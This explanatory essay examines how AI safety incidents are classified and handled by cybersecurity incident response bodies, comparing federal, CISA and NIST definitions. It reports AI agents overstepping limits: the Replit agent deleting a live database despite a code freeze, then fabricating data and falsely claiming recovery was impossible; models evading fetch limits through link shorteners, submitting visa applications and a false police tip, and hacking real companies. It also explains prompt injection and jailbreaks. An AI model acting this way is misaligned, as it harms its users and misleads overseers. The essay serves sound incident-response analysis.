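# Handling AI safety incidents through cybersecurity incident response

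## How cybersecurity incident response works and why AI incidents were sent there

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior harms, or nearly harms, people, property or the environment, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Examples include a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose and a software agent wiping a company's records while tidying its files. Governments and companies have begun to send such incidents to organizations that already handle computer break-ins: national response teams, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), industry information-sharing centers, and MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organizations with nobody directing them, and US agencies published practices for responding to that kind of event.

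These bodies were built to handle cybersecurity incidents, which are events that jeopardize, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system (legal wordings differ). Confidentiality fails when a thief copies a hospital's patient files. Integrity fails when someone secretly changes an account number in a payment ledger. Availability fails when a flood of junk traffic knocks a shop's website offline.

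### From report to closure

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives reports of these events and coordinates the response for a company, sector or country. The US government's general guide to the work is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-61r3. It divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, in which an organization decides who may shut a system down, works out which systems it has and what threatens them, and keeps backups and logs. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself.

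The 2012 edition showed incident response as a cycle that ended with a review and then began again. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition tells teams to pass on lessons as they learn them.

Suppose engineers at another company think a machine at a bank is attacking them, and the company calls the bank's incident response team. Nelson and colleagues give a nearly identical example of an outside report to take seriously. The first step is triage, in which a handler checks whether a security incident has happened and roughly estimates how bad and how urgent it is. If the facts meet the bank's written criteria, the team declares an incident and will probably put one person in charge of it.

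Next the team sorts the incident by type, such as data breach, ransomware or account takeover, and ranks it against the other incidents it is handling. The guide suggests weighing how critical the affected system is, what data the incident touches, how far the attack has got, who the attacker seems to be and how easily the bank can recover. It rejects handling incidents in the order they arrive. It calls this ranking, and the judgment of overall risk behind it, perhaps the most critical decision point in the process.

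In the investigation that follows, the handlers reconstruct the sequence of events, look for the root cause and preserve the evidence. Much of this work involves searching for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion that others can search for too, such as the internet address that received the stolen files. The team has to search other machines as well as the reported one, or it may underestimate the intrusion and leave it running elsewhere.

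Containment stops the spread, perhaps by cutting the machine off from the network. Eradication removes whatever let the intruder in or could let them back in, such as malware, hijacked accounts or an unpatched flaw. Some teams wait and steer the attacker into a monitored sandbox to learn more, but this is risky enough that the guide recommends consulting lawyers first. Finally, the bank restores its systems from clean backups, checks and monitors them, and declares the incident over according to criteria in its plan. An after-action report records what happened, what the team did and what it learned.

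People outside the team need information during the response. The guide distinguishes four kinds of communication: coordination among those doing the work, formal notification of customers and regulators, public statements, and sharing threat information with other organizations, which is usually voluntary.

### Who is on the other end of the line

The bank's own team does most of that work. The outside bodies differ mainly in who runs them and whom they serve, and their names are not fully standardized. *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024), from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), defines four basic types: the CSIRT; the product security team, which deals with flaws in what a vendor sells; the security operations center, which watches an organization's systems; and the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). It leaves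 national teams for a later version.

In practice, a national CSIRT acts as a country's team of last resort, taking charge of incidents that nobody else is responsible for. It often also serves the country's other response teams. Services vary between CSIRTs, since FIRST (2019) lists those a team might offer but does not expect any team to offer them all.

CISA is a government agency with a wider role than any response team. Besides taking in incident reports, it issues guidance and helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and foreign governments. The JCDC published the 2025 playbook for reporting AI incidents to CISA. An ISAC belongs to its members, who all come from one industry and use it to warn each other. A US bank with an intruder in its network might well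 run the response itself, report to CISA, and alert other banks through FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center.

Companies would tell them little if they feared that every detail would be passed on. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) addresses this with color labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. The version maintained by FIRST (2022) has four labels: RED, AMBER, GREEN and CLEAR. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) defines them for US agencies. RED information stays with the parties to the exchange unless the source explicitly permits sharing. AMBER information may go to people who need it within the recipient's organization and among those who rely on that organization for security information, while AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the organization. GREEN information may circulate within a community but not in public, and CLEAR information may be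 shared without limit. For example, a bank might mark a thief's server address TLP:GREEN so that every bank can block it, and mark the name of the employee whose password leaked TLP:RED. The labels depend on recipients honoring them, which is one reason FS-ISAC writes them into its operating rules.

### The Carnegie Mellon AI team

The first CSIRT, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), dates from 1988 and is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2023 the institute announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). According to Carnegie Mellon's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team would analyze and respond to threats and security incidents arising from AI, and research better ways to respond.

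Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team began operating partially in August 2023 and fully in October. Its founders modeled it on an ordinary CSIRT, with four parts: incident response, tools for discovering AI vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks the wider situation. Machine learning practitioners work there alongside network engineers and system administrators.

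Researchers, developers and anyone else who discovers an attack on an AI system, or a vulnerability in one, can report it through the web form that CERT/CC already had for software flaws. Greg Touhill, who directs the institute's CERT division, told Federal News Network, in *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, that reports come from government, industry and consumers. But the team concentrates on systems that defense and national security organizations use, and it looks for three things: traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses that an adversary can exploit in the machine learning itself, and flaws that allow a combined attack. The chatbot with the dangerous dose doesn't fit any of these very well, unless somebody tampered with it.

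The person reporting an AI incident may not know whether someone attacked the system. Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis, raised this problem in the description of her webinar, asking how to tell a design defect from data poisoning or an adversary's attack. In *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, she offers the AISIRT as the place to call. Suppose a bank's fraud detector starts letting fraudulent payments through. Its designers may have built it badly, someone may have slipped misleading examples into its training data (data poisoning), or a thief may have found a way to word transactions so that the detector misses them. The bank sees the same symptom in each case, but the remedies have little in common.

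Touhill said incidents are hard to sort because AI systems span several vendors' clouds and several programming languages, and because nobody can restore a model that keeps learning to its state when it failed. Many deployed chatbots do not learn from each conversation, but random variation in their output and vendors' updates cause much the same problem. He also told Federal News Network that some reports turned out to be "self-inflicted wounds", caused by developers who skipped good engineering practice in a rush to market. I think the difficulty of attribution is a decent argument for a shared point of contact, because people who must diagnose a fault before they know whom to call may not report it at all.

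*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That is a decent argument for a shared front door, because a caller who must diagnose the fault before knowing whom to call may call nobody."*

In May 2024, McIlvenny and Touhill presented their team's lessons at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering. The main one was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that mature security processes should evolve to handle them. They had found weaknesses throughout AI systems, which were hard to triage and diagnose because they were so complex, and the tools for identifying vulnerabilities were not good enough yet. McIlvenny guessed that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change. This account, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, came from two leaders describing their own team. Touhill had said earlier that the reports reaching CERT were all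 under embargo, so outsiders could not check much of it. The team also asked for reports of attacks and vulnerabilities, which would tend to lead it to conclude that AI problems are vulnerabilities.

The clearest development since then came in 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting site. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says the institute's staff helped to develop it. Anyone can use its form to report an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident and choose where the report goes. The site turns the answers into a machine-readable file; *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists the core fields as the reporter, system, class of flaw, description, kinds of impact and time. Reports can go to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. Experts from CERT/CC and the AISIRT review the reports sent there and, if they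 think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors.

McIlvenny wants this because people who find a flaw often tell only one vendor, though dozens of products may share the same model. CERT/CC has long dealt with that problem in ordinary software. Its *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), for example, covers one mistake in comparing file names that appeared in several companies' programs. The FLARE-AI form is broader than the 2023 intake because it accepts incidents. However, McIlvenny promises that the process will end in a public vulnerability note and a CVE number (the standard catalog number for a software flaw), which suit a product defect better than an injury to a person.

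### The case for reuse, and what it assumes

The AI field had little comparable of its own. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee found that harm reporting in AI was largely ad hoc, while software security had a well-established process for disclosing vulnerabilities. They wanted a specialized process for AI, so their paper supports copying security's process more than it supports sending AI incidents to security teams. Those teams already have staff who read incoming reports and contacts who respond to them. Touhill counted more than 3,900 companies with which CERT shares information, and a new body would need years to build those relationships. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gives legal protection to companies that share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Responders have already rehearsed routine tasks, such as preserving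 logs and deciding who may shut a system down.

Others have reasoned the same way. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) modeled its AI incident sharing on the CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities and an aviation safety scheme. Japan's AI Safety Institute advises organizations to add AI incident response to their existing frameworks, including security governance. US officials have also planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI.

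It is unclear how much spare capacity the security institutions have. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees in December 2026 that Congress needed to strengthen them. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, its new vulnerability coordination program.

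Even a well-funded team, however, assumes there is an adversary and a compromised system. The NIST guide's formal definition of an incident does not require an attacker, since it also covers violations of law or acceptable use policies, but all seven of the guide's examples involve one. Nelson and colleagues ask that decisions during an incident take account of other risks, including safety and AI, but they leave adverse events outside cybersecurity to others.

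The procedures rest on the same assumption. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, from an industry coalition on AI security, summarizes the usual response to a data breach, which is to isolate the compromised systems, analyze the logs, patch the vulnerabilities and restore from backup. If the medical chatbot gave the dangerous dose while working as its developer built it, the team can still take it offline and read the logs, but there may be no vulnerability to patch, and the clean backup contains the same model. Sharing information about incidents raises a similar problem. Banks exchange indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, because the same attacker may target them all. Another hospital with the same chatbot instead needs to know the model's version and the question that led to the dangerous answer.

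## Deciding whether an AI failure is a cybersecurity incident

Security procedures assume an attacker, but some of the definitions behind them also cover events without one. By late 2026, US officials had published four definitions of an incident, in federal law, a CISA exercise, CISA's AI playbook, and guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits. An event can meet one definition but not the others, often because of a single phrase.

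### Four wordings

The oldest definition is in section 3552(b)(2) of title 44 of the US Code, which Congress wrote for federal agencies and NIST borrowed for its general incident response guide. The official text on govinfo has two parts. Under Part (A), an event counts if it puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information in danger. The danger must arise "actually or imminently" and "without lawful authority". Part (B) covers an occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

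"Imminently" extends the definition to attacks that a team stops in time. "Without lawful authority" excludes cases such as an administrator wiping an old server as part of her job. Part (B) requires neither an intruder nor damage, so an employee who installs forbidden software has caused an incident even if the software is harmless.

When CISA ran a four-hour exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, it had to decide what counted as one. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, told CyberScoop that a cyber incident could mean danger to an AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created. The second part of that definition was new. It covers, for example, a payroll website written by a coding tool if an attacker finds a hole in it, even though the website runs no AI. Romans said the exercise was partly meant to give companies new to this work a shared vocabulary with the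 JCDC's older members.

CISA's 2025 playbook turned that scope into a working definition, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote in full in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop. The definition covers the AI system, any other system "enabled and/or created by" it, and the information stored on any of them. It also adds "without lawful authority" to the exercise's scope language, so a company that switches off its own chatbot has not caused an incident, even though the chatbot is no longer available. The playbook's definition has nothing like Part (B), so breaking a policy counts as an incident only if a system or some information is in jeopardy.

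The fourth wording deals with a different kind of event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices and defines a control incident. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for the most advanced AI. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight, and it applies whether or not the event affects anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

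Most of those words matter in practice:

- An agent is a system that can take in information and act on its surroundings by itself in pursuit of a goal. It usually consists of a model and software that gives the model tools.
- "Significant" keeps out trifles, but the agencies set no threshold and list severity scores as future work.
- "Implicit" brings in rules that nobody wrote down.
- "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

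### The AI system as source or target

NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that what they call a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident, under the federal definition, has a system or information as its target. The same event can be both. If a company's agent breaks into a supplier's server, the supplier has a cybersecurity incident and the company has a control incident. The supplier needs to remove the agent from its server, and the company needs to find out why the agent broke in.

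An AI failure can be a control incident without being a cybersecurity incident when an agent does something unauthorized that harms no computer system. The agencies' examples include agents that operate machinery, contact outsiders or move money without permission. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the distinction to an episode that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Nobody had hacked the model either. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident without a conventional intrusion, which seems right.

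Some control incidents may have no outside victim. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Those limits were Anthropic's own, so if the behavior was significant enough to count as an incident, Anthropic was the affected party.

NIST staff had proposed a similar division in May. Raunak and Cihon separated incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which AI is the subject, meaning that its use or failure causes the harm. The second category includes a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, a model that invents facts, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Control incidents, as defined in October, are only a small part of that category, and the term does not cover every AI failure without an attacker.

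### Why a hijacked agent counts as instructed

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a model so that it appears in response to a chosen trigger. NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source", so an agent that obeys an attacker's email counts as instructed, even though its operator would probably say that nobody instructed it. The agencies therefore do not treat actions caused by a prompt injection or an attacker's backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

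The classification makes practical sense because a hijacked agent has an attacker behind it, so the security team can find the message that hijacked it, block the sender and warn other companies. When nobody directed the agent, investigators instead have to work out why the model took that action and whether it would do so again, perhaps in other products that run the same model. Counting both kinds of event together would also make it hard to tell how often agents exceed their limits without any prompting. Hoefer points out that a jailbreak, in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions, can produce similar headlines to an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted, but only the jailbreak involves somebody trying to make the system misbehave.

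The word "primary" allows for mixed cases. Suppose hidden text in an email tells an office assistant to send a client file to an outside address. The mail filter blocks the message, so the agent sends the file through a colleague's account. The attacker requested the theft but may not have anticipated the workaround. If the response team investigates only the injected email, it will clean the inbox and return the agent to service without addressing its ability to bypass filters.

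### The Replit deletion

The best-known deletion by a coding agent happened in July 2025, before the October definitions. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI agent) on the Replit platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, he had built the whole app there, including its database, and had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a collection of business contacts.

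Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Geeks Around Globe, a small technology site, reports in *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The article also reproduces Lemkin's July 18 post complaining that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. In the 2026 vocabulary, at least some of those earlier lapses look like near-misses.

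Lemkin also says the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up what had happened, and that it claimed recovery was impossible. SFist (2025) describes screenshots of messages in which the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", said it had "panicked", and acknowledged an instruction to show every proposed change before making it.

A model generated that confession after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The claim about recovery was wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation describes a rollback that restores an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint, and the article on the Alicante blog says Replit recovered the data. Yet OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss. An incident lead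 who relied on either the agent's messages or that entry would have overstated the damage.

Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion. According to Geeks Around Globe, he apologized, and the company introduced separate databases and a safer rollback. These sensible engineering changes would help whether the next deletion came from an agent, an intruder or an employee's mistake.

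The control incident fits this case best of the four wordings, because an agent took a drastic action that nobody had requested, against an explicit rule. However, the October practices are meant mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Also, Lemkin, who set the rule, was a customer, while Replit ran the service. If "operator" means only Replit, Lemkin's freeze was not the operator's control. It seems more sensible to treat Lemkin as the operator of his own project, since he set the agent's tasks and limits.

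The deletion was probably a cybersecurity incident too. It destroyed information and made it unavailable until Replit restored it. The playbook's language about systems that an AI has created also applies, since the agent had helped to build the app. It is less clear whether the agent acted "without lawful authority", because nobody broke in and the agent had working access to the database. The definition leaves open whether working access is enough for authority or whether the freeze took that authority away. The second reading is closer to how people ordinarily talk about permission, since an employer can forbid a contractor to enter a room without asking for the key back.

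### Eight cases

The table applies the four wordings to the Replit case and seven others. "Exercise" is the 2024 scope as Romans described it, read literally.

| Case | Federal law | Exercise | Playbook | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out client files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: an attacker directed it |
| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: an attacker directed it |
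| A coding agent deletes a live database (Replit) | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorized | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server | Yes, for that company | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, if nobody directed it |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Only if any breach of law counts | No | No | Usually no |
| A screening tool is biased against some job applicants | Only if any breach of law counts | No | No | No |
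| A bug takes an AI service offline | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |

The first two rows are easy to classify because an attacker has compromised an AI system, the situation the security definitions were written for. The payment is harder to classify. The bank's records correctly show a transfer that took place, so it is hard to say that any information has lost its integrity, and a company's spending limit is not obviously a security policy. However, NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorized financial transactions as examples of control incidents. If an attacker's hidden message turns out to have prompted the payment, the case belongs in the first row.

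When an AI agent hacks a company, the playbook's AI definition usually does not apply, because the victim's server is neither an AI system nor something that an AI enabled or created. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists several roles that AI can play in an incident, such as writing more convincing phishing messages for an attacker. Only the role of victim or target meets the working definition that NIST shares with the playbook. The hacked company can still report an ordinary cybersecurity incident under the federal wording, but a report that describes only the hacked server could leave out the most useful fact about the intruder, that it was somebody's AI agent.

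In the outage, availability plainly failed, but it is hard to say whether a software bug acts "without lawful authority", because the phrase seems to apply only to somebody who could have had authority. Control Global, a trade publication on industrial control systems, quotes a broader definition from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which covers events "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". A team using that definition would count the outage as an incident. Keeping an open mind is also practical because, as the same article points out, a sophisticated attack can look like an equipment malfunction. The article gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

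### A harmful answer within the intended task

The self-harm and bias rows suggest a general rule that none of the four wordings applies when a system causes harm through an answer it gives while doing its intended job. The medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is a good test of this rule because the hospital installed it to answer questions about doses.

Part (A) of the federal definition does not seem to cover the chatbot's wrong answer. The statute defines information security as protection against things like unauthorized access, disclosure, disruption and modification, and a wrong answer is none of those. If the chatbot also writes the wrong dose into the patient's record, the record's integrity has arguably suffered, but the words "without lawful authority" probably exclude the case because the hospital gave the chatbot permission to write there. The same reasoning applies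 to the playbook.

Part (B) is a problem because it covers a "violation of law" without saying which laws. Read literally, it would make a biased screening tool a cybersecurity incident whenever the bias broke discrimination law, and it would also cover a delivery driver's speeding ticket. Since the definition belongs to a statute about information security, it makes more sense to read it as referring to laws on that subject. That reading is also closer to 18F's *Security incidents*, a handbook page from a former technology team in the General Services Administration. The page defines an incident by reference to information security and privacy policies, acceptable use policies and standard security practices, and doesn't mention law in general. The rule holds on this narrower reading, although a lawyer could reasonably argue for the literal one.

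The control incident definition excludes the wrong dose for two reasons. A chatbot that only answers questions may not be an agent, and if the answer was within the intended task, it did not exceed the limits of that task.

It is less clear whether a chatbot that encourages self-harm has caused a control incident. Operators of companion chatbots presumably have at least an implicit rule against encouraging suicide. If that rule helps define the chatbot's task, a reply that breaks it falls outside the task and could be called a control incident, provided the chatbot counts as an agent. But the agencies' examples all involve an agent acting beyond the conversation, such as by paying money, moving machinery or contacting outsiders. Raunak and Cihon list the encouragement of self-harm separately, as a malfunction. The narrower reading, which excludes such replies, is more natural, but it depends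 on the examples as much as on the definition.

The rule holds for the wrong dose, but a team should not count every harmful reply as "within the intended task" merely because the product was supposed to reply to people.

Some organizations already prepare for these failures without trying to fit them into a security definition. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has an exercise in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked video while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. Its guidebook is meant to connect information security response with AI incident response. NIST may eventually provide a category too, but Raunak and Cihon suggested that it might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which could leave out the biased hiring tool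 again. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced a report on the May workshop that covers both attacks on AI and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists an update to the general incident response guide as future work.

### Triage questions

The person on duty should save the evidence before classifying the failure. The 18F handbook tells staff not to turn off a computer that is behaving suspiciously, because they may lose evidence. The equivalent for an AI system is to keep the prompts, the outputs, the record of the agent's tool use and the exact model version. If the agent is still causing damage, the person on duty should stop it before saving the evidence.

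Then four questions cover most of the ground:

1. **Could somebody have directed this?** Look for hidden instructions in what the model read, tampering with its training data, and stolen accounts. If the answer is yes, or nobody knows yet, handle the event as a cybersecurity incident for now.
2. **Did any information or system lose confidentiality, integrity or availability without its owner's permission?** Include systems that belong to other people. If so, the owner has a cybersecurity incident, even if no human attacker was involved.
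3. **Did an agent take a significant action outside its limits that nobody directed?** If so, it is a control incident. If it came close, record a near-miss.
4. **Did an answer or decision within the system's task harm somebody, or nearly do so?** If so, it is an AI safety incident that the four wordings do not reliably cover, and someone still has to take charge of it.

A team should ask all four questions, because more than one answer can be yes. In the Replit case there was no sign of an attacker, so the first answer is no. The second is probably yes, and the third is yes. The fourth may also be yes, since Lemkin received a false statement that his data could not be recovered, and helping him with the database was part of the agent's job.

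### Where careful readers still disagree

Some of the hardest arguments about whether a failure is an incident involve implicit rules. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model submitted an invented tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. The Philadelphia police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

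According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Some readers will say that no operator needs to write down a rule against lying to the police about a murder, while others will point out that the model stayed within Anthropic's list of prohibitions on a task that encouraged it to use web pages.

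They could also disagree about whether the action was "significant". Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That fairly describes what happened, but a false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents clear instructions about the task and its limits, and to set their own criteria for severity. Doing both in advance would prevent some of these disagreements, though the instructions and criteria won't cover everything an agent might do.

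"Uninstructed" is just as hard to apply when the task is hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Permission to attack a simulated target probably does not extend to a real one, which would make the actions uninstructed, although one could argue that the testers asked for hacking and the models complied. Even if the actions were uninstructed, the configuration mistake could still explain more of what happened than any choice the models made.

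Ordinary users also complicate the October wording, under which an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, but a customer may be neither. Suppose a customer politely asks a shop's AI agent for a $900 refund and the agent pays it, although the shop's limit is $200. In everyday English the agent followed an instruction, but under the October wording the payment was uninstructed unless asking for too much makes the customer an adversary.

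## Deciding whether the safety team or the security team leads

The shop now has to find out why its AI agent paid a $900 refund against a $200 limit. A security team would first check whether the customer used someone else's account or reached a payment function that ordinary customers can't use. A safety team would first ask why the model exceeded the limit and how often it would do so for other customers. In a small company the same engineer may do both jobs, but the two starting points lead to different evidence and repairs.

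### What counts as fixed

The security team keeps records of logins, network traffic and calls to the payment system, which show who did what and with which permissions. Its work is done when it has closed the access path. In this case, it can make the payment system reject any refund above $200, whatever the agent requests. The team then retries the $900 refund, confirms that it fails and closes the ticket.

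Besides the prompts, outputs and model version saved at triage, the safety team needs the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the model's settings. According to CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), investigators should save the raw output because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice from the same input. For the same reason, one correct refusal after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, so the team runs many test conversations and compares the failure rate before and after changing the model's instructions or training.

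Suppose the agent went over its limit in 6 of 200 test conversations before the change and in none of 200 afterward. The change seems to have helped, but zero failures in 200 independent trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. (The usual rule of thumb, for 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of trials.) If 10,000 customers a month asked for more than the limit, as many as 150 could still get it, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

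The payment cap is the better first fix because it works every time. But it doesn't stop the agent from waiving a return deadline. If the model tends to give in to polite customers, the safety team's tests are more likely to reveal that.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) attributes part of this difference to how the two fields decide when to stop. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so safety work can stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such stopping point, so the system's owner has to choose the criteria for accepting the remaining risk. The shop's security team can close its ticket because it blocked one path, but the next customer may look for another.

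### Sorting by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides the fields by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security deals with deliberate attacks. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line might garble. She attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check that it matches. This catches accidental changes, but it doesn't stop Eve, who changes the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code to guard against Eve, because nobody can compute one without a secret key.

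The example is a good argument for employing both safety and security specialists, because a tool that works against accidents can fail completely against an attacker. It is less useful for deciding who leads on the first day, when nobody may know whether there was an attacker.

Jailbreaks are deliberate, so under this division they seem to belong to security. Yet most companies that mention jailbreaks in their vulnerability rules exclude them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found eight that did so and three that accepted jailbreaks. Google's stated reasons were that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

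### Should the two teams merge?

The leaders of Carnegie Mellon's AI response team told the RSA Conference that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, want the terms kept apart, but they give several reasons for the teams to work closely together. An attacker can hijack a self-driving car and make it crash, or use a predictable bias in a model for targeted disinformation. Repairs can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. Publishing more about how a model works helps people debug it but may show attackers where it is weak.

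They also draw on a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. It points to fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which often distinguish accidents from malicious acts and set objectives for both. This supports managing the two risks jointly more than it supports having a single team.

The opposing worry is that security will crowd out safety. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that much of what laws and frameworks call safety is already a form of security, because it enforces boundaries that a developer drew and provides no evidence that the deployed system's risk is acceptable. The paper's example of the shift from safety to security is the UK government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime.

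The renaming is decent evidence of one government's priorities, but it doesn't show what would happen inside a company that merged its response teams. Piao and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held 1,130 incidents, and found that vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities although most of the incidents involve content safety. Because journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, the database probably overrepresents offensive or dangerous output, which anyone can see, and underrepresents intrusions that are hard to notice. Even so, a team organized around technical flaws is likely to receive many reports that it has no procedure for.

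Much of the disagreement seems to be about who may close a ticket. A merged team would avoid most of the objection if it still measured the model's behavior before closing a ticket, but the critics would be right if it closed every ticket that lacked an access path.

### What the bug bounties accept

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their rules show which problems a company's security team considers its responsibility. Only 48 of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI in their policies. Of those, nine accepted reports of unauthorized access to data, an ordinary security flaw, and none excluded them. Ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. For harmful or insecure output, ten accepted reports and twelve excluded them. For hallucination, one accepted reports and six excluded them. The numbers are small and date from August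 2025.

The vendors that refused did so because the model was behaving as expected, the reporter had shown no security impact, nobody could reproduce the problem consistently, the problem had no direct fix, or the risk was low enough to accept. These are reasonable grounds for a security team to decline a ticket. But several of them could apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation out of fifty, and somebody would still need to work on that urgently.

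Companies tend to accept prompt injection as a security flaw when it hurts someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. Microsoft rates an injection as "critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. The rating drops to "important" if the victim has to click something.

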